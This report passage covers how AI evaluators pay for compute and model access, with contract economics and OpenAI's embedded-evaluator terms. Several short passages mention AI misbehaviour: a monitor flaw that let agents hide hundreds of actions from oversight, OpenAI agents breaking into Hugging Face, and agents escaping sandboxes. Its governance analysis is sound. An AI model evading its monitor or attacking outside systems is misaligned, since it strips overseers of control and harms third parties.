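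An evaluator that uses a grant to pay full price for tokens, instead of accepting the developer's credits, can still lose access to the model. The developer can close the evaluator's account or decline to share the next model before release. For work on unreleased models, this risk puts more pressure on the evaluator than the loss of credits would, because only the developer can provide access.

### Evidence of pressure

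METR has been unusually open about how these relationships affect its work. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as an example.

METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. Companies could leave the exercise silently. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and in some cases it chose not to make an unflattering claim. It also removed some details supporting its main claims without telling readers. Some of these omissions may have been good editing, since an unflattering claim can also be weak.

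METR kept control of the final text. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, for notice rather than approval, and made minor edits in response. It had less freedom in August 2025, when OpenAI required approval of METR's report on GPT-5.

This is direct evidence that dependence can affect a report, but METR attributes the effect to its relationships with companies as a whole, so we can't tell how much of the pressure came from free tokens. METR might have made the same compromises if it had paid for every token, because it would still have needed the companies' cooperation.

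There is also some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a developer without ending the relationship. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, reported several flaws in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The following month, OpenAI chose METR for a new, larger assessment. This is only one case, and OpenAI was under public pressure at the time to accept outside scrutiny. Cases where an evaluator quietly lost access would also be much harder to notice.

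Comparing METR's assessments with and without company involvement would not isolate the effect of borrowed resources. METR's home page lists 22 risk assessments and marks three as having no company involvement. All three covered DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese models with public weights. Nearly all the others covered closed American models, so any difference in tone could come from the models themselves. A fairer test would have two evaluators assess the same model, one with credits from its developer and the other without.

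### How METR, AVERI and Epoch AI pay for computing

METR refuses funding from AI companies, takes no payment for its risk assessments, and cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, people who work at frontier AI companies. The rule on donations used to be looser. Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding.

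METR uses its free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would affect more than its work on one developer's models. When *Clarifying METR's auditing role* came out, METR had compute credits and some non-public access from developers, but no formal commitment that either would continue.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has a similar rule. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts API credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*.

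Treating cash and credits differently makes some sense. An evaluator can't pay salaries with credits, so no one on the staff earns more by pleasing the supplier. Credits also tend to cost a developer less than their list price. But an institute that has planned its year's testing around credits would have to cancel some tests if the credits disappeared, so the rule protects the research programme less well than it protects the people who write the reports.

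Epoch AI, by contrast, received a $600,000 grant for its compute budget in July 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. At $2.50 a GPU-hour, that would pay for 240,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than the hypothetical evaluator in earlier examples needs in a year. Epoch AI can spend the money with whichever supplier suits the work, and no developer can cancel the grant.

Epoch AI does, however, take money from AI companies for other work. It built its FrontierMath benchmark with OpenAI and has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. Before taking on a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and it promises to disclose sponsorship and data agreements. Developers that are also clients could still influence which projects it pursues.

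Epoch AI also depends heavily on a single funder. Coefficient Giving provided about $47.8 million of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount. This is a risk to its continuity, but the funder isn't the company whose models Epoch AI is testing.

For compute alone, Epoch AI has the better arrangement, but METR and AVERI have stricter rules about payment from developers. An evaluator could combine the two by refusing developers' money and paying for its tokens from a grant, though an evaluator that uses as many tokens as METR might need a much larger grant than Epoch AI's. Who contributed to the grant and who chose the evaluators would also matter, since a pooled fund that included money from AI companies could compromise independence again.

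An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still have to work on the developer's machines. AVERI took no compensation for its 2026 test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, but ran the test on Google's cloud. Confidential computing hid AVERI's questions from Google and Google's weights from AVERI. The added computing cost was under 5%, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

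This setup protected AVERI's questions but did not give AVERI full control. Google's own services signed and checked the proof that the machine was running the agreed code, and the parties could not inspect all of that code. AVERI graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report. The public got an account of the method but no safety score.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Embedded evaluators get much deeper access than an API provides, but they depend on the developer for nearly everything they use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for accepting this dependence. Some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. The company's monitoring and procedures can matter as much as the model, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently. An outsider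 who sees only the final version can't examine much of this.

Apollo's main example is a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Apollo argues that the behaviour arose much earlier in development than the stage outsiders usually test. Three outside researchers investigated the attack, but according to MINT Lab, the scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training.

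The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, starting with a two-day visit. They had so much material to review that they relied heavily on AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites this reliance as a reason to doubt how complete the investigation was. More time would have let people check more of the material themselves.

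In a closer arrangement between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site and issued their devices, which never left the premises. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor.

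OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI later said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. They would need OpenAI to give them access again to repeat their tests on the internal system.

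On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The table draws on Mother Jones, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that quotes many of the terms.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Who controls the work |
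| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI supplies the compute, selects the staff Apollo can interview and may withhold some information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets priorities within a run, access and resources agreed with OpenAI |
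| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests after training | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Goodfire uses its own platform, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

METR has the clearest claim to control over the design of its investigation, because it can decide what to look for within the chosen training run and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

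Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. It studies the internal workings of models and reports its findings mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may still make the models safer, but it gives the public less of an outside check on OpenAI.

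Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the most detailed public terms. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use of the models and how easily misbehaviour could be detected. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

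Those terms are better than the ones in the summer, when METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions at all. Readers may still have to accept some of Apollo's conclusions without seeing the evidence, but they will know that evidence is missing.

The rule for interviews is stricter. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. So an employee could tell Apollo about a serious problem that Apollo couldn't describe in its report. But the rule may also prevent Apollo from publishing a rumour or one person's misunderstanding as fact.

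Critics object most strongly to OpenAI's control over whom the evaluators meet. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee could hardly report a problem this way without the company knowing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots and that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

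Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the outside teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but critics with no such dispute share its concern about access.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Developers also reasonably fear that visitors could take secrets to a rival. That fear justifies keeping sensitive data on OpenAI's devices and checking who enters the building. It is a weaker reason for choosing which employees an evaluator can question, since someone cleared to see source code and unreleased models already has access to some of the company's most valuable secrets.

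OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. A disagreement between an evaluator and OpenAI about a serious finding would show more clearly how much protection these offer. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the relationships over time, but it will still decide whether to invite Apollo back after the four months, even if Apollo's reports are unfavourable.

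## Contracts that secure capacity and price

An embedded evaluator gets its computing from the developer, but one that rents its own must decide how much to commit to in advance. With no commitment, it pays only for what it uses but may find no machines available when a model arrives. A one-year contract secures the machines, but the evaluator also pays for them in months when it has little to test.

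A shortage of computing has made this choice harder. In October 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Amazon Web Services (AWS) had largely sold out its capacity through 2027, according to CNA's *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says*. He was talking about large blocks of computing, and he said AWS always leaves some capacity for customers who haven't committed. But engineers discussing his remarks reported trouble renting ordinary AWS servers on demand and similar limits at other suppliers, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). The shortage could therefore also affect evaluators who test closed models, because their sandboxes run on ordinary servers.

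### Six kinds of contract

A customer using on-demand capacity pays by the hour for whatever machines are free, with no guarantee of getting one. The customer can stop at any time, so the supplier bears the cost of idle machines. Akash Network, a marketplace for rented GPUs, put the median on-demand price of an H100 at $3.38 an hour in August 2026. The GPU cloud Nebius raised its own price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. It also raised its price for ordinary processors by 25%.

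Posted prices are a poor guide to whether a machine is available. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys buyers and sellers of computing, reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* that suppliers change them only occasionally. It found that on-demand capacity for every type of GPU was sold out in early 2026 because customers who already had machines would not give them up.

Interruptible capacity, which AWS calls "spot", is spare computing that the supplier rents out at a discount and can take back. The supplier again bears the cost of idle machines, and availability is even less certain. In June 2026, a spot machine with eight H100s cost between $16.53 and $54.38 an hour in Virginia, depending on the data-centre zone, compared with an ordinary price of $55.04, according to DoiT's *AWS EC2 p5.48xlarge*. In Ohio, DoiT listed the same machine at about $12 an hour, with a disruption rate of 10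 to 15%.

An evaluator can use interruptible machines for short, separate jobs, such as grading transcripts with an open-weight judge model. They are a poor fit for a two-day rollout unless the harness can save its progress and resume. Their discount can also disappear in a shortage. SemiAnalysis saw customers competing to pay $14 an hour for an interruptible B200, a newer Nvidia processor. That summer, AWS charged $12.36 an hour for a B200 with a guaranteed reservation.

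A short reservation gives the customer a set number of machines between fixed dates. AWS sells these as Capacity Blocks. According to AI Radar, a block can include up to 64 machines and last up to six months, and customers can book it up to eight weeks ahead. They pay the whole fee when they book, so they pay even for machines they end up not using. *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* says that the price on the day of purchase applies even if AWS raises its prices before the block starts.

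AWS raised Capacity Block prices by about 15% in January (ITPro, *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*), about 20% in July (Converge Digest, *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations*, 2026) and about 15% in October (finanzen.net, *Amazon-Aktie*). Just before the October rise, an H100 cost $5.19 an hour in the United States and $4.72 in London or Tokyo. Together, the three rises took the hourly price of an H200 in most regions from $4.33 to about $6.87.

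In a longer reservation, the supplier sets machines aside for one to five years and the customer pays whether or not it uses them. This assures availability as long as the supplier delivers. These contracts account for most spending on GPU rental, and SemiAnalysis says large GPU clouds want commitments of at least a year and prefer two or three. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

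Under a committed-spend contract such as an AWS Savings Plan, a customer gets a discount for agreeing to spend a set number of dollars every hour for one or three years, and pays that amount even if it uses less. Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price*, which tracks AWS prices, listed an on-demand price of $6.88 per H100-hour in April 2026. The price was $5.42 with a one-year plan covering any type of machine, and $4.33 with a one-year plan covering a single family of machines in one region. A Savings Plan doesn't reserve any machines, so an evaluator could commit for three years and still find none available when it needed to run a test.

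For closed models, the nearest equivalent to a reservation is reserved model throughput. The developer, or a cloud supplier it has licensed, keeps a set number of tokens per minute available to one customer, which pays for them whether or not it uses them. This is a stronger promise than a high rate limit, which only caps how much a customer may send.

An evaluator can use the size of its test to work out how much throughput to request. The hypothetical test in the section on suppliers used 5.67 billion tokens. To finish it in five days and keep the rest of a ten-day window for setup and fixing faults, the evaluator would need about 790,000 tokens a minute, more than three times what it got when it shared the endpoint with three others. A yearly contract would be wasteful because the evaluator needs the higher rate for only those five days. Before release, it would have to negotiate the throughput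 with the developer as part of its access.

| Contract | What the supplier promises | Who pays for idle capacity | Is availability assured? | Price per H100-hour in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-demand | A price for machines that happen to be free | Supplier | No | $3.38 median; $4.50 at Nebius |
| Interruptible | A discount on spare machines it can take back | Supplier | No | $1.50 to $6.80 at AWS |
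| Short reservation | Set machines on fixed dates | Evaluator | Yes, for those dates | About $5.43 to $5.97 at AWS |
| Multi-year reservation | Set machines for a year or more | Evaluator | Yes | $2.35 for a one-year contract |
| Committed spend | A discount on later use | Evaluator, up to the sum promised | No | $4.33 to $5.42 at AWS |
| Reserved model throughput | Tokens per minute of one model | Evaluator | Yes, up to that rate | Sold by the token rate |

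These prices come from different months and suppliers, so the table doesn't reliably show how much an evaluator would save by switching contract types. AWS also costs more than the smaller GPU clouds for most contract types.

### How much to reserve

Suppose an evaluator is deciding whether to reserve one more GPU-hour in every month of the year. At a reserved price of r, the extra hour costs 12r over the year. In each month when the evaluator would use it, the evaluator avoids a cost c, which is whatever it would otherwise have paid or lost by not having that hour. If it would use the hour in k months, it saves k × c. The reservation is worth making if k × c is more than 12r, which is the same as:

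k / 12 > r / c

The evaluator should therefore keep adding capacity as long as the share of months in which it would use one more hour is greater than that hour's reserved price divided by the cost of going without it.

The invented evaluator uses 10,000 GPU-hours a month for eight months of the year, 30,000 for three months and 60,000 for one. Suppose that a GPU-hour costs $2 reserved and $3 on demand, which are also invented prices. The reserved price is two thirds of the on-demand price, so reserving an hour in every month of the year is cheaper only if the evaluator would use it in more than eight of them. It would use the first 10,000 hours in all twelve months but the next 20,000 in only four, so it should reserve only 10,000 hours a month.

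| Reserved each month | Hours not covered in the year | Yearly cost at $3 per missing hour | Yearly cost at $8 per missing hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 230,000 | $690,000 | $1,840,000 |
| 10,000 | 110,000 | $570,000 | $1,120,000 |
| 19,167 (the average) | 73,333 | $680,000 | $1,046,667 |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | $810,000 | $960,000 |
| 60,000 | 0 | $1,440,000 | $1,440,000 |

Reserving the average saves only $10,000 compared with reserving nothing, because the evaluator would pay for 9,167 unused hours in each of the eight quiet months, at a cost of about $147,000 over the year.

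The last column of the table shows what happens if on-demand machines are not available. A missing hour might then cost $8, because the evaluator has to pay a much higher price elsewhere or report without a test it had planned. The ratio falls to a quarter. The evaluator uses the second block of 20,000 hours in a third of the months, which is more than a quarter, so it should now reserve 30,000 hours. It still shouldn't reserve the 60,000 hours it needs in the busiest month. That would be worthwhile only if a missing hour cost more than $24, the price of reserving an hour all year to use it once.

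The cost of doing without is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose the evaluator expects that, without a reservation, it can sometimes rent on-demand machines for $3 an hour and will lose $8 for each hour it can't. Reserving 30,000 hours is worthwhile only if the average cost of an unreserved hour exceeds $6, so the evaluator would need to think the chance of finding no machines was above 60%. That would have been reasonable to believe in early 2026, when SemiAnalysis found on-demand GPUs sold out.

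Short reservations can cost less than year-round ones. If the evaluator reserves 10,000 hours all year and books the other 110,000 in short blocks at a hypothetical $4 an hour, it pays $680,000 and has every hour it needs. That is $280,000 less than it would lose with a year-round reservation of 30,000 hours and no blocks. A release might slip after the evaluator has paid for a block, but even if it had to pay twice for a quarter of its blocks, they would cost an average of $5 an hour, compared with $6 for each hour used when capacity is reserved all year but needed for only four months.

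This works only if the supplier has blocks to sell and the evaluator knows the date early enough to book. AWS's limits would cover the invented evaluator's heaviest week, when it needs about 357 GPUs, or 45 machines with eight each. After the October price rise, that week would cost about $361,000 in the United States, all due at booking. A small non-profit may not have that much cash available, even if it could afford the same amount spread over a year.

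With real prices, the rule also supports reserving only the amount an evaluator uses nearly all the time. At Holori's April prices, AWS's restricted one-year plan cost 63% of the on-demand price and its flexible plan 79%. An evaluator would save money with the restricted plan only if it used the committed amount in at least eight months of the year, and with the flexible plan only if it did so in at least ten.

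Monthly totals can make a reservation look better than it is. An evaluator that reserves 10,000 GPU-hours a month has about 14 GPUs available day and night. If its staff start tests in the morning and the machines are idle by evening, it may use only half of what it pays for. The evaluator should apply the rule to hourly or weekly use if it has the records. It can also fill idle time with work that has no deadline, such as repeating old tests.

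An evaluator that can spread its work across the year needs less of the expensive capacity that covers peaks. If the invented evaluator moved half of its extra release testing into continuous checks, it would use at least 14,583 hours every month. Reserving that amount would lower its yearly cost to $515,000.

### What a volume guarantee adds

Under a volume guarantee, a third party promises to cover the shortfall if buyers purchase less than an agreed quantity. The supplier lowers its price in return for guaranteed sales. The buyers get the lower price without promising anything themselves.

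Suppose a supplier with a list price of $3 agrees to sell GPU-hours at $2 if someone guarantees sales of 100,000 hours. A foundation provides the guarantee. If evaluators buy q hours:

- the evaluators save $1 × q
- the foundation owes the supplier $2 × (100,000 − q)

If the evaluators buy 80,000 hours, they save $80,000 and the foundation pays $40,000. If they buy 50,000, they save $50,000 and the foundation pays $100,000. The guarantee saves more than it costs only if the evaluators buy more than about 66,667 hours. This is the same two-thirds threshold as in the reservation rule, because the foundation has reserved the hours on the evaluators' behalf.

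This calculation slightly overstates the benefit of the guarantee because it assumes that the evaluators would have bought all of those hours at $3. An evaluator that buys an extra hour only because the price has fallen to $2 gains less than $1 from it. However, if the contract lets the foundation use the hours it pays for, the foundation can recover some of their value by giving them to a university group.

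The best-known example comes from medicine. In 2012, Bayer's contraceptive implant Jadelle cost $18 and Merck's Implanon cost $16.50. The Clinton Health Access Initiative (2015) estimated that an implant cost less than $5 to produce. Orders were small and unpredictable, so the companies kept prices high and left factory capacity unused. Health ministries bought few implants because of the price.

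The Gates Foundation, the governments of Norway and Sweden, and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation guaranteed six years of contraceptive implant sales, covering 27 million implants from Bayer and 13 million from Merck. Bayer's price fell to $8.50 per implant on 1 January 2013, according to the Gates Foundation's *Innovative Partnership Reduces Cost Of Bayer's Long-Acting Reversible Contraceptive Implant*, and Merck matched it that year. Sida's *Guarantees*, a summary by the Swedish aid agency, gives the guarantee's total value as $409 million, of which Norway's agency took on 49%. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Guaranteed Impact* gives $340 million, the cost of 40 million implants at $8.50 each.

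Buyers soon ordered more than the guaranteed amount. *Scaling Up Access to Implants* (Braun and Grever, 2020), an evaluation of the programme, found that purchases for the world's 69 poorest countries rose from 1.7 million implants in 2010 to 10.8 million in 2018, and that the lower price saved more than $500 million. Some of the 42 people interviewed, all of whom had been involved, warned that it was hard to say how much each family-planning effort had contributed because so many had started at the same time. Demand had also been rising before the guarantee.

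The low price had drawbacks. A manufacturer's representative told Braun and Grever that thin margins made it hard to win support within the company for more factory capacity. The manufacturers also stopped most of their help with training health workers, so donors and governments had to pay for it. *What Have We Learned?*, a study of a different contraceptive, criticises such guarantees because global targets, rather than each country's needs, can determine how much countries buy. The Gates Foundation was wary of offering another guarantee. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the Foundation feared a "sale effect", in which companies raise their prices so that they can cut them in return for a guarantee.

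Most differences between computing and implants make a guarantee less useful for computing. Bayer and Merck had spare capacity and uncertain demand. In 2026 cloud suppliers had little spare capacity and could sell nearly every hour to someone else, so they had no reason to halve prices for a guaranteed buyer. Evaluators are also tiny customers, whereas the implant donors paid for most of the contraceptives that aid programmes bought. A guarantee of 100,000 GPU-hours amounts to about 11 GPUs running for a year, while SemiAnalysis describes AI developers signing single contracts for 24,000 to 48,000 GPUs.

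Surplus implants could be stored, but an unused hour of computing is lost. The implant design was also decades old, so the guarantors could be fairly sure that women would still want it six years later. A foundation that guaranteed six years of H100 use could end up paying for processors that evaluators no longer wanted.

A guarantor might still help with credit. GPU clouds borrow against their long contracts, so they care whether a customer will be able to pay. SemiAnalysis describes large cloud companies signing contracts with smaller ones and passing the computing on to an AI developer, because lenders trust the large company more. A foundation could similarly sign for an evaluator whose grants run for only a year. The evaluator might then get a contract it would otherwise be refused, or a smaller deposit, even if the hourly price stayed the same.

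In the implant programme, two of the largest buyers, the American aid agency USAID and the United Nations Population Fund, could not legally sign multi-year guarantees, so others had to take on the risk. A government testing institute with an annual budget may face the same restriction.

### Whether to sign for several years

An evaluator that signs a multi-year contract risks paying more than the market price, being left with outdated hardware and being unable to leave.

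Prices have both risen and fallen in the past three years. An H100 cost around $8 an hour in early 2024, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. By December 2025 it cost $2.85 to $3.50, according to Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025). AWS cut its on-demand H100 price by 44% in June 2025. A customer that had earlier committed at 40% below the old price would then have paid about 7% more than a new customer with no commitment.

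In 2026 prices rose instead. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that H100 rents were up 35% since January. A Russian article based on the same figures, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives the rise as 54%. Both report much larger rises for the H200 and B200. By August, customers with fixed-price contracts from the previous two years were paying less than the market rate, according to UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, though they could expect an increase when those contracts ended.

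Nobody can predict prices with much confidence, but an evaluator can calculate how far they would have to fall for a long contract to cost more than a series of short ones. At Holori's April prices, AWS's flexible three-year plan cost about 7% less per hour than its one-year plan, so renewing the one-year plan annually would cost less if prices fell by more than about 7% a year. A supplier in China quoted 84,000 yuan a month for an eight-GPU server on a five-year lease, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. That was only 3.4% below a recent one-year quote from another region. If those two quotes are comparable, a price fall of less than 2% a year would be enough to cancel the saving.

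These discounts are too small to justify a long contract on price alone. The better reason to sign one is to guarantee access to machines, and for that an evaluator usually needs to reserve only the computing it uses steadily each month. The contract shouldn't run longer than the evaluator's funding.

Old hardware has kept its value better than many people expected. The six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October 2026 than in January. But an evaluator needs processors that can run the models it tests. SemiAnalysis says that the largest open-weight models run best on Nvidia's newest linked systems, while older H100s are still good value for training. An evaluator with a three-year H100 contract could therefore have machines that are a poor fit for a new model but that other customers would still rent, and it would want the right to transfer them.

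An evaluator also pays extra to stay flexible. AWS's one-year plan for any kind of machine cost 25% more per H100-hour than its plan for one machine family in one region. AWS's *One Year EC2 Instance Savings Plans are now available* (2025) advertises savings of up to 40% for the restricted plan. The flexible plan may still be cheaper in the end for an evaluator that expects to test larger models next year, because the evaluator could move its commitment to newer processors.

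Deposits make it harder to leave a supplier. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers have agreed to prepay more than 20% of contracts lasting over four years. If the supplier fails, the evaluator may lose that money as well as access to the machines. By October 2026, investors had begun to doubt whether heavily indebted GPU clouds could earn enough, according to Asianet Newsable. A cheap contract with one of these companies could be riskier than a more expensive one with Amazon.

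For most evaluators, a one-year reservation for their steady computing needs makes more sense than a multi-year one, with short reservations added for model releases. A longer contract is worth considering if its discount is much larger than these, or if the supplier lets the evaluator adjust or end it.

### Clauses for each risk

| Risk | Clause | What it should settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market prices fall below the contract price | Price reset | The price index, how often the price changes, and a cap on any rise |
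| New models need newer processors | Hardware substitution | How many newer GPU-hours the evaluator gets for each old one |
| The evaluator has less work or loses its funding | Transfer or resale | Who may take over the hours, and the few reasons for which the supplier can refuse |
| A release needs extra machines | Surge rights | The number of GPUs, the notice required, the price, and the days of use each year |
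| The supplier closes the account during a test | Notice before suspension | A notice period longer than the test, and access to logs throughout |
| The supplier tells a developer about the evaluator's work | Confidentiality | Protection for client names and usage records as well as data |
| The supplier fails, or the evaluator has to leave | Exit | The return of unused deposits, time to copy data, and proof of deletion |

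A price reset needs an index that tracks the kind of contract the evaluator has. In the first quarter of 2026, SemiAnalysis' price for one-year H100 contracts rose, while the rental data behind the Andreessen Horowitz figures at one point showed H100s about 23% cheaper than in January. An evaluator whose one-year contract followed the rental data would have got a price cut that the contract market did not justify, and few suppliers would agree to such terms. A reset that could also raise the price would have exposed the evaluator to the later rise. An evaluator with a fixed grant may prefer to give up part of any price fall in exchange for a cap on increases.

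The contract should let the evaluator exchange reserved hours on one type of hardware for hours of equal value on another. At Nebius's October prices, a B200-hour cost $8.50 and an H100-hour $4.50, so 10,000 H100-hours would convert to about 5,300 B200-hours. If the contract only allows a move to "equivalent" machines, the two sides could end up arguing during a test about which machines qualify.

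Being able to resell computing time helps an evaluator that loses its funding or needs different hardware. SemiAnalysis heard of customers subletting parts of their clusters in early 2026, so there was a market for spare hours. Before reselling, the evaluator would have to remove its test questions and any sensitive logs, and the supplier would reasonably want to check who the new user was.

Surge rights let the evaluator call up extra machines without fixing the dates months ahead. Their value depends on what short reservations cost. If the hypothetical evaluator can make a short reservation at $4 an hour and its surge price is $3, it could pay up to $1 an hour for the surge right without being worse off. It might pay somewhat more if release dates often slip.

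The notice period before suspension should cover the longest test the evaluator expects to run, which could take more than 20 business days. A supplier will want an exception for emergencies, such as an agent escaping its sandbox and attacking other customers. The contract can let the supplier isolate the affected machines at once while leaving the rest of the account open. Evaluators should tell the supplier before signing that their agents try to break into computers on purpose, because this work makes them unusually likely to set off the supplier's security alarms.

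Confidentiality clauses often focus on the customer's files. The supplier's billing records could also be sensitive if they show that an evaluator rented hundreds of GPUs just before a developer's release. A supplier with a stake in that developer should agree to keep such records from the staff who manage the investment.

An evaluator probably won't get all of these clauses while machines are scarce. SemiAnalysis says that suppliers can now demand larger deposits, longer terms and the start dates that suit them. A price reset or surge right could cost a supplier a lot of money in a rising market. Clauses on notice, confidentiality and help with leaving cost it little unless something goes wrong, so a small customer has a better chance of getting them. The evaluator can do without a price reset in a one-year contract, because it will renegotiate soon, but it would be taking a large risk without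 one in a three-year contract.

When an evaluator reserves model throughput from a developer, the contract should name the exact version of the model, state whether the promised rate counts both input and output tokens, and extend the test window if the service fails. Advance notice of suspension matters more here than with a GPU supplier, because the evaluator cannot get the model from another company.

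## Joint purchasing and publicly owned computing

Few cloud suppliers will rewrite a contract for a customer as small as an evaluator. Several evaluators buying together would have more bargaining power because they would spend more. They could also share reserved machines, so that a member with a release to test could use those another member didn't need that month. How much this saves depends on how much their busy periods overlap.

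### What pooling saves

Take three evaluators that each have the invented year from earlier examples: eight months at 10,000 GPU-hours, three at 30,000 and one at 60,000. A GPU-hour costs $2 reserved and $3 on demand. Buying separately, each does best by reserving 10,000 hours a month and spends $570,000 a year, for a total of $1.71 million. If they pool, the cost depends on how their busy months line up:

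| Busy months | What the pool needs each month | Best monthly reservation | Hours bought on demand | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All coincide | 30,000 in eight months, 90,000 in three, 180,000 in one | 30,000 | 330,000 | $1.71 million |
| Only the major release coincides | 30,000 in two months, 50,000 in nine, 180,000 in one | 50,000 | 130,000 | $1.59 million |
| None overlap | 50,000 in nine months, 80,000 in three | 50,000 | 90,000 | $1.47 million |

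Pooling saves nothing if all three evaluators are busy in the same months, because their combined demand rises and falls just as each one's does. If their busy months never overlap, exactly one member is busy each month, so the pool can reserve 50,000 hours a month and use all of them. This saves $240,000, or 14%.

Peaks tend to coincide around major model releases, because many evaluators want to test the same flagship model before the same date. Evaluators that specialise in different developers might get closer to the middle row, where they all test one major release but are otherwise busy at different times, which would halve the saving. They might do better by adding a member whose work doesn't follow AI releases, such as a university group that runs climate simulations and can pause them for a fortnight.

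Negotiating an 8% discount on every hour would save the three evaluators about $137,000, even if all their peaks coincided. But their combined order of $1.71 million is tiny for a large cloud company, so they would probably have to join a much bigger group of buyers to get that discount.

If the supplier suspends the pool's shared account, all three evaluators lose access to their machines at once. The pool's operator can also see which member's usage has suddenly risen, which could reveal that a developer is about to release a model.

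### Europe's research cloud frameworks

GÉANT, the association of Europe's national research networks, has negotiated cloud terms for universities and research institutes since 2016. Its third framework, OCRE 2024, covers 39 countries and runs for five years from February 2025. GÉANT held one competition among suppliers and agreed standard terms with the winners (Mina, Taylor and colleagues, 2025, *OCRE 2024 Framework Agreement*). Each institution then signs its own contract under those terms.

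According to *OCRE 2024*, a presentation for the project (Wets, 2025), the framework gives research and education institutions a discount of at least 8%, does not oblige them to buy, and prohibits using customers' data to train AI. Suppliers must also waive these institutions' egress fees if those fees are below 15% of monthly spending.

Institutions spent $140 million through GÉANT's frameworks in 2024. Wets gives the project's own estimate that OCRE 2024 will cost $7 million in total and bring $213 million in benefits, counting both discounts and the competitions that institutions didn't have to run themselves. At the minimum discount, spending at the 2024 level would save only about $12 million a year, or $60 million over five years, so most of the claimed benefit has to come from larger discounts, growing use or avoided paperwork. CESNET, the Czech research network, reports savings of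 up to 30% in *Cloud services (OCRE)*. Jisc, the British network, reported savings of more than £4.5 million under the previous framework, according to OCRE.

Some of the discount pays for administration. Jisc's *OCRE 2024 cloud framework* lists a 3.5% fee. If Jisc charged this fee on the discounted bill, the three evaluators' saving would fall from $137,000 to about $82,000.

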